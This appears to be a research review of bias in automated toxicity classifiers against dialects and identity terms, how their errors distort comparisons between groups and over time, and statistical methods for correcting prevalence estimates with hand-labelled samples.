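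Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues provide an extreme case in *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection* (2023). They generated 16,008 lines of video game chat containing identity terms and other nouns. Four people labelled a sample, and a statistical model extended their labels to the rest. By those labels, 51% of the lines were toxic. Perspective flagged 14% of the lines, while ToxBuster, a classifier from the game company Ubisoft, flagged 88%. Perspective therefore missed at least 73% of the toxic lines, and ToxBuster flagged at least 76% of the harmless ones. Perspective looks less biased if one counts only false positives, because it flagged so few lines.

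Equal error rates can mislead, since a classifier that gives every comment the same label has the same error rates for every group. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce bias by adding copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. In a classifier for sexist tweets that already used word vectors adjusted to reduce gender bias, swapping cut the false positive equality difference from 0.049 to 0.008. But AUC on the templates was only 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

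The weighting results on Civil Comments are more convincing. The false positive rate on templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and the share of abuse missed fell from 6.8% to 6.1%. Lower scores alone could explain the drop in false positives, but not the drop in missed abuse. A researcher who needs only a total may not have to repair the classifier, because a hand-labelled sample is sometimes enough to correct the count.

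### What word lists leave out

Kennedy and colleagues' penalty affects only the words on its list, and weighting has the same limitation, so both miss new slang until someone adds it. Dialect is especially hard to cover because African American English differs from other varieties in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that automatic methods struggled with bias against both words and dialects, and that correcting doubtful labels worked better.

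A longer list of identity terms brings in words with other meanings, such as "black", "straight" and "blind", which often have nothing to do with identity. Van Dorpe and colleagues listed "fairy" as a term for a gay man, but their annotators tended to treat lines containing it as harmless, perhaps because fairies appear in video games.

Building the list automatically can make this worse. Schäfer and colleagues hid 751 words statistically associated with identity groups, as a comparison for their own method. The words associated with Muslims included "world" and "Europe". Toxicity F1 fell to 0.55, but a carefully chosen list might have lowered it much less.

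### Writing the policy into the prompt

A language model that applies a written policy can cover a new group without retraining. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, built a system that looks up the relevant passages of a hate speech policy and uses a language model to judge whether a text violates them. They wrote 1,380 test sentences about three groups that such policies often omit: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans who identify with animal characters). They added these groups to their system's policy and left the other systems unchanged.

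| System, hate categories only | F1 on HateCheck | F1 on the three new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Willats and colleagues' system | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective | 0.851 | 0.143 |

Perspective's last score implies it caught only about 8% of the hateful sentences about the new groups. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only one system had a policy that named those groups. Willats and colleagues also work for the company behind that system. One of them helped create HateCheck, so their policy may fit its sentences unusually well.

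Editing the policy for one group also changed the results for another. When Willats and colleagues removed furries from the protected list, the share of hateful sentences about Trump voters that the system caught fell from 94% to 86%, and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged rose from 15% to 25%. A developer who changes the rule for one group therefore needs to retest the others.

Prompts also make the choice of policy visible. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives one example that allows slurs used without dehumanising intent and another that requires removing slurs "regardless of intent". Under the second policy, a model that removes a reclaimed slur is following its instructions, and the remedy is to change the policy. But a clearer policy may not be enough. In *Policy Over Purpose*, definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions, and the definition Wang and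 Song tried helped little.

### Giving the model context

A moderation policy can't identify the speaker, and when a post uses a reclaimed slur, the text often doesn't either. Contextual inputs could supply some of this missing information. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example moderation prompt with fields for the poster's username, biography, country, follower count and recent posts.

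The MultiPRIDE competition is the best test of whether information about a post's author helps classifiers recognise reclaimed slurs. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, describe its dataset of 4,983 posts, each labelled by five people. The best F1 from text alone, averaged over the two classes, was 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. A program that never labelled anything as reclaimed would score between 0.45 and 0.48. Agreement between annotators fell in the same order (alpha of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.16), so unreliable labels probably explain some of the gap between languages. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) also cites the small amount of data, the shortage of reclaimed examples and cultural differences in how people reclaim slurs.

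Adding author biographies, which were available in Italian and Spanish, lowered scores in 15 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Some teams blamed generic biographies, such as "Music lover", which give no information about how the author uses a slur. Better systems might benefit from longer histories or information about the relationship between two users, but this competition didn't test either.

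Even the good scores from text alone may depend on shortcuts. Ferrando and colleagues searched for posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed slurs. In Italian, some altered spellings of a slur appeared only in reclaimed posts, while "trans" was almost never labelled as reclaimed. The best Spanish result came from a team that used simple classifiers, and *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong performance from counts of words and letter sequences. A system that treats "pride" as a sign that a post is friendly has learned the identity-term shortcut in reverse, and may pass an attack on people at a Pride march as harmless.

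The loss of privacy is easier to establish than the benefit. A platform would have to process the biographies and past posts of everyone it moderates to help the minority who reclaim slurs. Inferences from that material can also be wrong. The network that Tedeschini and Fasulo trained to recognise LGBTQ+ affiliation agreed with a language model's guesses only 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, and nobody had checked those guesses with the users. Once abusers know that biographies affect moderation, they can edit their own to look like members of the group they attack.

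Giving the model a description of the forum is less intrusive than giving it a user's profile. On a forum for gay parents, the model can treat the word "gay" as weaker evidence of toxicity without classifying any of the members. Preceding messages also reveal less than a profile does, but they need testing too, since adding the parent comment made the model's errors worse in Yue's study.

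## How do classifier errors distort comparisons between groups?

Classifier errors can make two equally abusive groups look different, or hide or reverse a real difference. Existing corrections reduce the gaps in error rates between groups but do not eliminate them, so the problem affects any study that compares groups by toxicity scores. Published comparisons by dialect, sexuality and gender rarely include enough hand-checked posts to distinguish differences in behaviour from differences in classifier errors.

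### The flagged rate

The flagged rate is the share of a group's texts that a classifier flags. It combines the abusive texts that the classifier catches with the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose 5% of posts in each of two communities are abusive, and a classifier catches 80% of the abuse in both. But it wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in the first community and 8% in the second, perhaps because its members mention their identity more often.

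- First community: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%
- Second community: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 11.6%

The second community looks twice as abusive as the first, although the true rates are identical.

Missed abuse can reverse a real difference between two communities. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% in both, and 6% of posts are abusive in the first and 8% in the second. The classifier catches 90% of the abuse in the first but only 65% in the second, where people use insults that were rare in its training data.

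- First community: 0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 6.3%
- Second community: 0.08 × 0.65 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 6.1%

The less abusive community now looks slightly worse.

Neither distortion can happen if both groups have the same error rates. The gap between the flagged rates is then the true gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. If those rates are 80% and 2%, communities with 5% and 10% abuse would have flagged rates of 5.9% and 9.8%. The communities are still ranked correctly, but the twofold difference between them shrinks to about 1.7-fold.

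When abuse is rare, false positives cause most of the distortion because there are far more harmless texts to misclassify. At 5% prevalence, a one-point gap between groups in the false positive rate changes the flagged rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point gap in the true positive rate changes it by 0.05. An 8-point excess of missed hate, like the one Wang and Song found for statements about women, would lower the flagged rate by only 0.4 points, which is still enough to hide a small real difference.

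Identity-term bias affects comparisons between groups of authors as well as between the groups that posts mention. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts containing "gay" and 2% of other harmless posts. If gay users include the word in 30% of their harmless posts and straight users in 2% of theirs, the false positive rates are 7.4% for gay users and 2.4% for straight users, even if the classifier has no information about who wrote each post.

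### A demonstration on news comments

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) showed in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* how such errors can change the results of an ordinary statistical analysis. They took 448,000 comments from Civil Comments that human annotators had labelled for toxicity and for what the paper calls disclosure of racial or ethnic identity. They ran each regression twice, once with the human toxicity labels and once with Perspective's labels for the same comments.

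Perspective agreed with the annotators on 92% of the comments, and its F1 was 0.79. But it was more likely to call a comment toxic by mistake if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was only 0.121, yet the conclusions of both regressions changed:

- The first regression predicted identity disclosure from a comment's toxicity and the number of likes it received. With Perspective's labels, a researcher could miss the direct relationship between likes and disclosure, because toxicity seemed to account for it.
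- The second predicted toxicity from likes and disclosure. Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes, whereas the human labels showed no detectable effect.

Both conclusions that changed concern likes, which were almost uncorrelated with Perspective's errors (correlation 0.007). Errors related to one variable can therefore distort the estimate for another variable in the same model. The false effect of likes was small, though, and in a sample this large even tiny effects become statistically significant.

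The term "disclosure" is a little misleading. Civil Comments raters marked the groups a comment mentions, so an outsider's remark about Black people counts the same as a Black person's self-description. The F1 of 0.79 also seems too high for toxic comments alone and is probably an average over the toxic and harmless classes. At 92% accuracy, an F1 that high for toxic comments would require at least 15% of the comments to be toxic, and raters called far fewer toxic in Civil Comments as a whole.

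Classifier errors can exaggerate a relationship as well as weaken it, although researchers often assume that they can only weaken it and that any difference found must therefore be real. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that this assumption holds for a simple linear regression with one predictor and random errors. With several predictors, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can push a result in any direction. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that had used trained text classifiers, 85% reported a performance figure such as precision, but only 19% mentioned that the classifier had mislabelled some texts, and one corrected its results.

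### African American English

A classifier can treat groups of users differently even if their posts contain no identity terms. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and the equivalent "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, even though speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

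To measure the effect, Sap and colleagues used two large collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had used census data and tweet locations to learn which words are typical of Black and white neighbourhoods. They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied its main negative label.

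| Training collection | Label | False positives, African American English | False positives, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

If 5% of tweets in each dialect were abusive and the classifier caught 80% of them, then with the false positive rates in the second row, it would flag 28.7% of tweets in one dialect and 8.3% in the other.

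Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Its training tweets came from a search for terms in a hate speech lexicon. Annotators had labeled 77% of them offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly everything offensive will be accurate on such data.

The gap in the table is probably too small, because the human labels also overstate how offensive the dialect is. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. When given no information about dialect, workers answered 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The size of the drop is uncertain because three-quarters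 of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Prejudiced annotators can distort labels in both directions. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2022 study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would overestimate abuse by Black users and underestimate abuse against them.

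Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets without human labels. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. For tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. Many African Americans tweet in other varieties of English some or all of the time, so the smaller gap is unsurprising, and dialect is a poor stand-in for race in a study of authors.

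Treating these gaps as bias means assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, an assumption Sap and colleagues state in a footnote. This is a sensible starting point for an audit, but not for a study of which group is more abusive, because whether the groups differ is the question under study.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a way to rely less on the assumption. They trained simple classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and applied them to tweets by people who mostly wrote in Black-aligned or white-aligned language. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. But the n-word ending in -a was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets, which might explain the difference, so they repeated the comparison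 using only tweets that contained this word. They did the same for the b-word.

In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear. For the n-word, unbiased classifiers should have produced the opposite gap, since white users are more likely to mean the word as an attack. The result is therefore good evidence of bias even without human labels, although tweets containing the same slur can still differ in other ways.

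The classifier that produced the 17.3% and 6.5% figures was trained on the same 25,000-tweet collection as Sap and colleagues' first classifier, and both teams estimated dialect with the same method. Yet Sap and colleagues' averages were more than twice as high for both dialects. The teams built different classifiers, selected tweets differently and summarised the outputs differently, so even studies that find a gap in the same direction can report very different levels.

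Developers can reduce dialect bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on features of African American English. False positives fell substantially, with little loss in detecting hate speech. But older classifiers remain in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier from the company that makes Detoxify, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. Its score for identity-based hate was 8.8 times as high, though two scores close to zero can produce a ratio that large.

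*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, on pairs of texts with the same content in both dialects, so differences in content can't explain the results. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the African American texts and frequently preferred the other version. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma et al., 2025) added cues about the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that language models sometimes changed their verdict on whether a text was hate speech. How often they did so varied by ethnicity, and larger models did so less often. The dialect gaps measured in 2019 therefore probably overstate the gaps in the best current models, but a researcher who uses a small open classifier to save money may still get similar ones.

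### Drag queens and white nationalists

Most comparisons between groups have no agreed answer to check the classifier against. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared two groups whose correct order is hardly in doubt, at least if the question is who spreads hate. The study used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States and by white nationalists. Perspective scored a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of the white nationalists.

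Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute this to mock impoliteness, the exchange of playful insults that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. A classifier that can't recognise the playfulness will have a high false positive rate on such tweets. The white nationalists' style probably contributed too, because polite wording lowers the true positive rate. ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, reports that white supremacists use little profanity online, and recommends that platforms give profanity less weight.

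Together the two errors can overwhelm a large real difference. In this invented example, white nationalists post 20 times as much abuse as drag queens:

| Group | Abusive tweets | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag queens | 1% | 80% | 10% | 10.7% |
| White nationalists | 20% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |

Some of Perspective's high scores may have been correct by its own definition, since a stranger might well find a friendly insult rude. In that case, the mistake would be treating a toxicity score as a measure of hate. The drag queens in the study were public entertainers with a distinctive style, so the result doesn't give an error rate for LGBTQ users in general. Later tests with reclaimed slurs and queer slang found similar errors in other classifiers, which makes the explanation more believable.

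### Pronoun groups on Twitter

The true ranking of gender groups by toxicity is unknown. Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, sampled 4,051 Twitter users who listed pronouns in their profiles and divided them into eight groups. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user, for a total of 3.9 million, and scored the tweets for toxicity with a version of Detoxify trained on data meant to reduce identity-term bias. The table gives the share of tweets that scored above 0.9 and the share that contained profanity.

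| Pronouns | Toxicity above 0.9 | Contains profanity |
|---|---|---|
| she | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| he | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| she/they | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| they | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| he/they | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| she/he/they | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| they/xe | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| he/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% |

According to the paper's text, less than 1% of every group's tweets were highly toxic, which conflicts with these figures. Non-binary groups had higher rates in both the text and the figures.

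Dorn and colleagues suspect that Detoxify misreads the dialect of queer communities. They noticed harmless swearing in some of the flagged tweets, but didn't label a sample from each group, so the false positive rates are unknown. If every group posted the same amount of abuse and Detoxify caught the same share of it, a difference of only about 3.6 points in the false positive rate would account for the whole gap between "she" and "he/they/xe". A difference that size is quite possible, given that Veloso and colleagues measured a 7.8% false positive rate on queer slang.

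The difference could also be real. The non-binary groups seemed to receive more highly toxic replies, and people under attack may write toxic replies themselves. The difference in scores between binary and non-binary users was highly significant (t = 125.72), which rules out chance as the explanation but not Detoxify's errors.

Within groups, profanity clearly raises a tweet's toxicity score. In Dorn and colleagues' counts, about 25% of tweets with profanity from "he/they/xe" users scored above 0.9, compared with about 3% of their other tweets. Among "she/they" users, the shares were 16% and 2%. Dorn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that profanity has no link to the score, because the groups that swear most have the fewest toxic tweets. That pattern shows only that profanity can't explain why the groups that swear less have higher rates.

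Reports of such findings tend to assume too early that the additional flags are errors. In *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article from the institute where the research took place, Cohen writes that tweets by non-binary users are more likely to be "misclassified as toxic", but the study showed only that Detoxify flagged them more often. Kristina Lerman, who co-wrote the study, says more cautiously in the same article that the observations may not reflect reality.

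Dorn's follow-up study of reclaimed slurs can't show how common Detoxify's errors are, because the researchers deliberately searched for them. A random sample of flagged and unflagged tweets from each pronoun group, labelled by people who know the dialect, would give a much better estimate.

### How the choice of system changes the gap

In their template test, Fasching and Lelkes put each group's name in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so an unbiased system would give every group the same average score. The table shows the average scores for two of the groups.

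| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

A researcher who averaged OpenAI's scores would conclude that Christians face hostility almost twice as intense, but would find practically no difference using Mistral's endpoint on the same sentences.

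Part of this gap may depend on how hate speech is defined. Most definitions treat religion as a protected characteristic but not being "woke", so a system that applies one strictly should score attacks on woke people lower. A system that looks for hostility of any kind should score both groups alike. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition, but the systems seem to have tended towards the narrower one. Hateful sentences averaged 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.79 for race, but 0.56 for level of education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. The names for some groups included slurs, which probably raised the averages for race and sexual orientation.

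Using the same threshold for every group doesn't prevent distortion. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's endpoint flags texts scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above about 0.63, regardless of the group. A group whose sentences receive lower scores will still have more of them go unflagged.

The systems also disagreed about slurs in friendly sentences. When a sentence used a slur for Black people but called them great people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.855 and 0.998, depending on the slur, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. If Black users post the n-word in a friendly way more often than white users do, and the systems score those posts like the test sentences, Black users would appear much more hateful in a study using Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in a study of the same posts using OpenAI's endpoint.

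Fasching and Lelkes had no human ratings to show which system's gap was closest to the truth. They are now comparing the systems' ratings with people's, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. Newer systems have since succeeded these, so the gaps may have changed.

### Comparing many groups at once

Studies of many groups often rank them or report the gap between the best and the worst. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, from a simple keyword list to two recent multilingual guard models. They compared each system with an individual native speaker of each language on separating hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. The system did worse than the speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in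 Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

They also found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if a study reports only false positives. This can happen when the system recognises so little of the language that it flags almost nothing in it. A researcher using such a system to compare countries might conclude that speakers of that language were unusually polite.

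Chance alone also produces a gap between the best and worst of many groups. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of exactly 10% in all eleven languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 harmless texts in each. The measured rates will typically be off by about 3 points, and the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is between 9 and 10 points. With 1,000 texts per language, the expected gap would still be about 3 points.

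## Do the errors cancel out in an average, and can they be corrected?

False positives raise a measured total and missed abuse lowers it, so these errors partly cancel in an average. They cancel completely only by coincidence, and collecting more comments doesn't remove the remaining error. A researcher can correct the total by hand-labelling a random sample of the same comments. Comparing groups requires enough hand labels from each group. No correction removes mistakes in the hand labels.

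### What more data can't fix

In the community where 5% of posts are abusive, the classifier flags 11.6%. The flagged rate will usually fall within 2 percentage points of 11.6% in random samples of 1,000 posts, and within 0.06 points in samples of a million. A larger sample reduces random error but not the systematic error of 6.6 points, so the sample of a million gives a wrong estimate with a very small margin of error.

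Errors in opposite directions can produce a correct total. If 5% of posts are abusive and a classifier catches 80% of them, the missed abuse makes up 1% of all posts. A false positive rate of about 1.05% would add the same number of false flags, so the classifier would flag 5% of posts. But if abuse doubled to 10%, the same classifier would flag only 8.9% of posts.

A site-wide figure can also be right when the figures for two groups within it are wrong. This may happen if most of the false positives fall on one group and most of the missed abuse falls on the other.

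### Changes in what people talk about

Researchers sometimes accept that a classifier gets the level of abuse wrong but trust it to show the trend. This works if the classifier's true and false positive rates stay constant, although the flagged rate then understates the change in abuse.

However, the overall false positive rate can change even if the classifier doesn't. Suppose that it wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments that mention an identity and 1% of the rest. If such mentions make up 5% of harmless comments, the overall false positive rate is 1.45%. Then a court rules on same-sex marriage, and their share rises to 20%:

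- Before: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%
- After: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%

If 5% of all comments are abusive both before and after the ruling, and the classifier catches 80% of them, the flagged rate rises from 5.4% to 6.7%. A researcher would report that toxicity rose by about a quarter, although the share of abusive comments did not change.

Comment length could have a similar effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. If a site allowed longer comments, more of the abuse would come after that point and measured toxicity could fall.

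### Changes in the classifier

The classifier may change during a study. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. The number of prompts that Perspective rated as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, though its counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

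That drop may not be the same size on an ordinary forum. *RealToxicityPrompts* took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of Perspective's scores, so it contains unusually many texts that the old version scored highly. Some of those scores were probably flukes that any new version would have lowered. But scores also fell for ordinary comments. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) followed comments on news stories through 2022 and found that in May Perspective began giving many of them much lower scores.

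Retraining can change rankings as well as levels. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to score what the models wrote and kept the old scores when it added new models. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking, including one OpenAI model that rose from 35th place to 23rd.

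Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones and to publish the date of scoring. They also suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it regularly to detect changes in the classifier. Researchers won't be able to rescore texts with Perspective after 31 December 2026. Anyone with an unfinished series will have to rescore the old texts before then or start again with another classifier, unless the texts are in the archive of scores that Hartmann and colleagues published.

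### Correcting with known error rates

If a researcher knows the error rates, simple algebra recovers the prevalence. Solving the flagged-rate formula for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the earlier example of two equally abusive communities, the classifier caught 80% of the abuse in both. The table shows their flagged rates corrected twice, once with each community's own false positive rate and once with the average of the two false positive rates.

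| | Flagged rate | Own FPR | Corrected with own FPR | Corrected with a shared FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 5.9% | 2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Second community | 11.6% | 8% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Correcting with each community's own error rates gives the right answer. Using a shared rate is worse than not correcting, because it makes the second community look seven times as abusive as the first, compared with twice as abusive before correction. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both flagged rates, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, and then divides both results by a number smaller than 1, which always widens it.

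The correction is also very sensitive to errors in the rates. Suppose a researcher estimates the second community's false positive rate from 200 harmless posts. The estimate will usually fall between 4.2% and 11.8%. The lower figure gives a prevalence of 9.8% and the higher one gives −0.3%, which is impossible.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this noise by estimating the prevalence and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the hand labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but makes the estimate less variable. They developed the method for estimating how often a language model fails when another model judges its answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that allowed error rates to vary with the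 judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. A study of online abuse could instead use separate error rates for comments that do and don't mention an identity, though it would need enough hand labels of each kind.

### Using labels from another time or place

Hand labels are expensive, so researchers often label one set of comments and apply what they learn to others. Wu and Resnick show that this requires one of two assumptions:

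- **Stable score distributions.** Abusive comments get the same range of scores in both sets, and so do harmless ones. Only the prevalence changes. Reusing old true and false positive rates depends on this assumption.
- **A stable calibration curve.** A given score means the same probability of abuse in both sets. If 30% of comments scoring 0.6 were toxic last year, 30% of them are toxic this year.

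Assuming a stable calibration curve can give a very different estimate from assuming stable score distributions. In one simulation with a weak classifier, the true prevalence was 60%, but wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve gave an estimate of 24%. In another, the true prevalence was 33%, and wrongly assuming stable score distributions gave 98%. A more accurate classifier reduces the error from a wrong assumption. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption gave 53% in one case and 63% in the other, when the true prevalence was 60% in both.

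Wu and Resnick then applied both assumptions to real comments on the same news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They used about 3,460 comments from August 2021, labelled by crowd workers, to estimate toxicity in every week of 2022. The estimates averaged 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit. But towards the end of the year, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other. The margins of sampling error were small compared with the difference between the estimates under the two assumptions.

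The change to Perspective in May 2022 provided a useful test. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for each version of the classifier, using the same labelled comments. The estimates that assumed a stable curve barely changed with the new version, while the others dropped sharply. Comments on three platforms are unlikely to have become less toxic in the same week, so a stable calibration curve seems the better assumption for this kind of data.

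It still isn't safe for comparing groups. The curves differed somewhat even between platforms, and a comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two. Identity-term bias breaks both assumptions because it raises the scores of harmless comments that name a group. Their score distribution then differs from that of other harmless comments, and a high score for a comment that names the group is weaker evidence of abuse.

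### Correcting with a random sample of the same comments

A researcher who labels a random sample of the comments under study doesn't need either assumption. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample to measure the classifier's average error and subtracts it from the full count:

estimate = average classifier label over all texts + average of (human label − classifier label) over the hand-labelled texts

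Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 posts from the second community. On average, 50 will be abusive, and the classifier will flag 40 of those and 76 harmless ones. That makes 116 flagged posts against the researcher's 50, so the classifier overcounts by 6.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from the classifier's estimate of 11.6% gives a corrected estimate of 5.0%.

The 95% margin of error is ±1.8 points. If the researcher had ignored the classifier and reported that 50 of the 1,000 posts were abusive, the estimate would have been 5.0% ± 1.4 points. Using the classifier made the estimate less precise because it disagrees with the human on 86 posts, and the number of disagreements varies more from sample to sample than the number of abusive posts does.

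Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the classifier a weight, λ. For an average, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes the weighted estimate as:

estimate = λ × (average classifier label over all texts) + average of (human label − λ × classifier label) over the hand-labelled texts

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 uses the hand labels alone. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, so the researcher can choose the value that gives the smallest margin of error. When the corpus is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the covariance between the human and classifier labels divided by the variance of the classifier labels, which here is 0.0342 / 0.1025 = 0.33.

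| Estimate from 1,000 hand labels | First community (FPR 2%) | Second community (FPR 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 5.0% ± 1.4 | 5.0% ± 1.4 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 5.0% ± 1.1 | 5.0% ± 1.8 |
| Weighted correction | 5.0% ± 0.9 (λ = 0.67) | 5.0% ± 1.2 (λ = 0.33) |

Even with the best weight, running the classifier on millions of posts from the second community improves the estimate only as much as about 320 more hand labels would. In the first community, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes, the improvement equals that from nearly 1,100 more labels. With 1,000 labels from each community, a comparison of the two would have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so it could still miss a real difference between rates of 5% and 6%.

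Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled texts come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Researchers can ensure this by labelling a random sample, but not by labelling comments that users reported. The guarantee that weighting won't make the estimate worse is also only approximate, because researchers have to estimate the weight λ from the data, and may estimate it poorly if they have few labels.

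### Choosing which comments to label

Simple random sampling is wasteful when abuse is rare, since 950 of the 1,000 labels in the example go to harmless posts. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the researcher label some kinds of comments more often than others. It replaces each text's label with a corrected value:

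corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the classifier's output and anything else known about the text. Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher chose it for labelling. An unlabelled text keeps its prediction. If the researcher labels one text in 100, each error found counts 100 times, since it stands for about 99 similar errors in texts that nobody checked. A labelled harmless post with a prediction of 1 gets an absurd-looking corrected value of 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99, but the average is right even if the predictions are badly biased.

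The method mainly assumes that the researcher knows π for every text and that π is never zero. Labels from last year's posts therefore can't correct this year's, because this year's posts had no chance of being labelled. If the researcher in the example labelled 500 flagged and 500 unflagged posts from the second community, the margin would fall to about ±1.0 points. The same approach lets a researcher label more posts from a small group.

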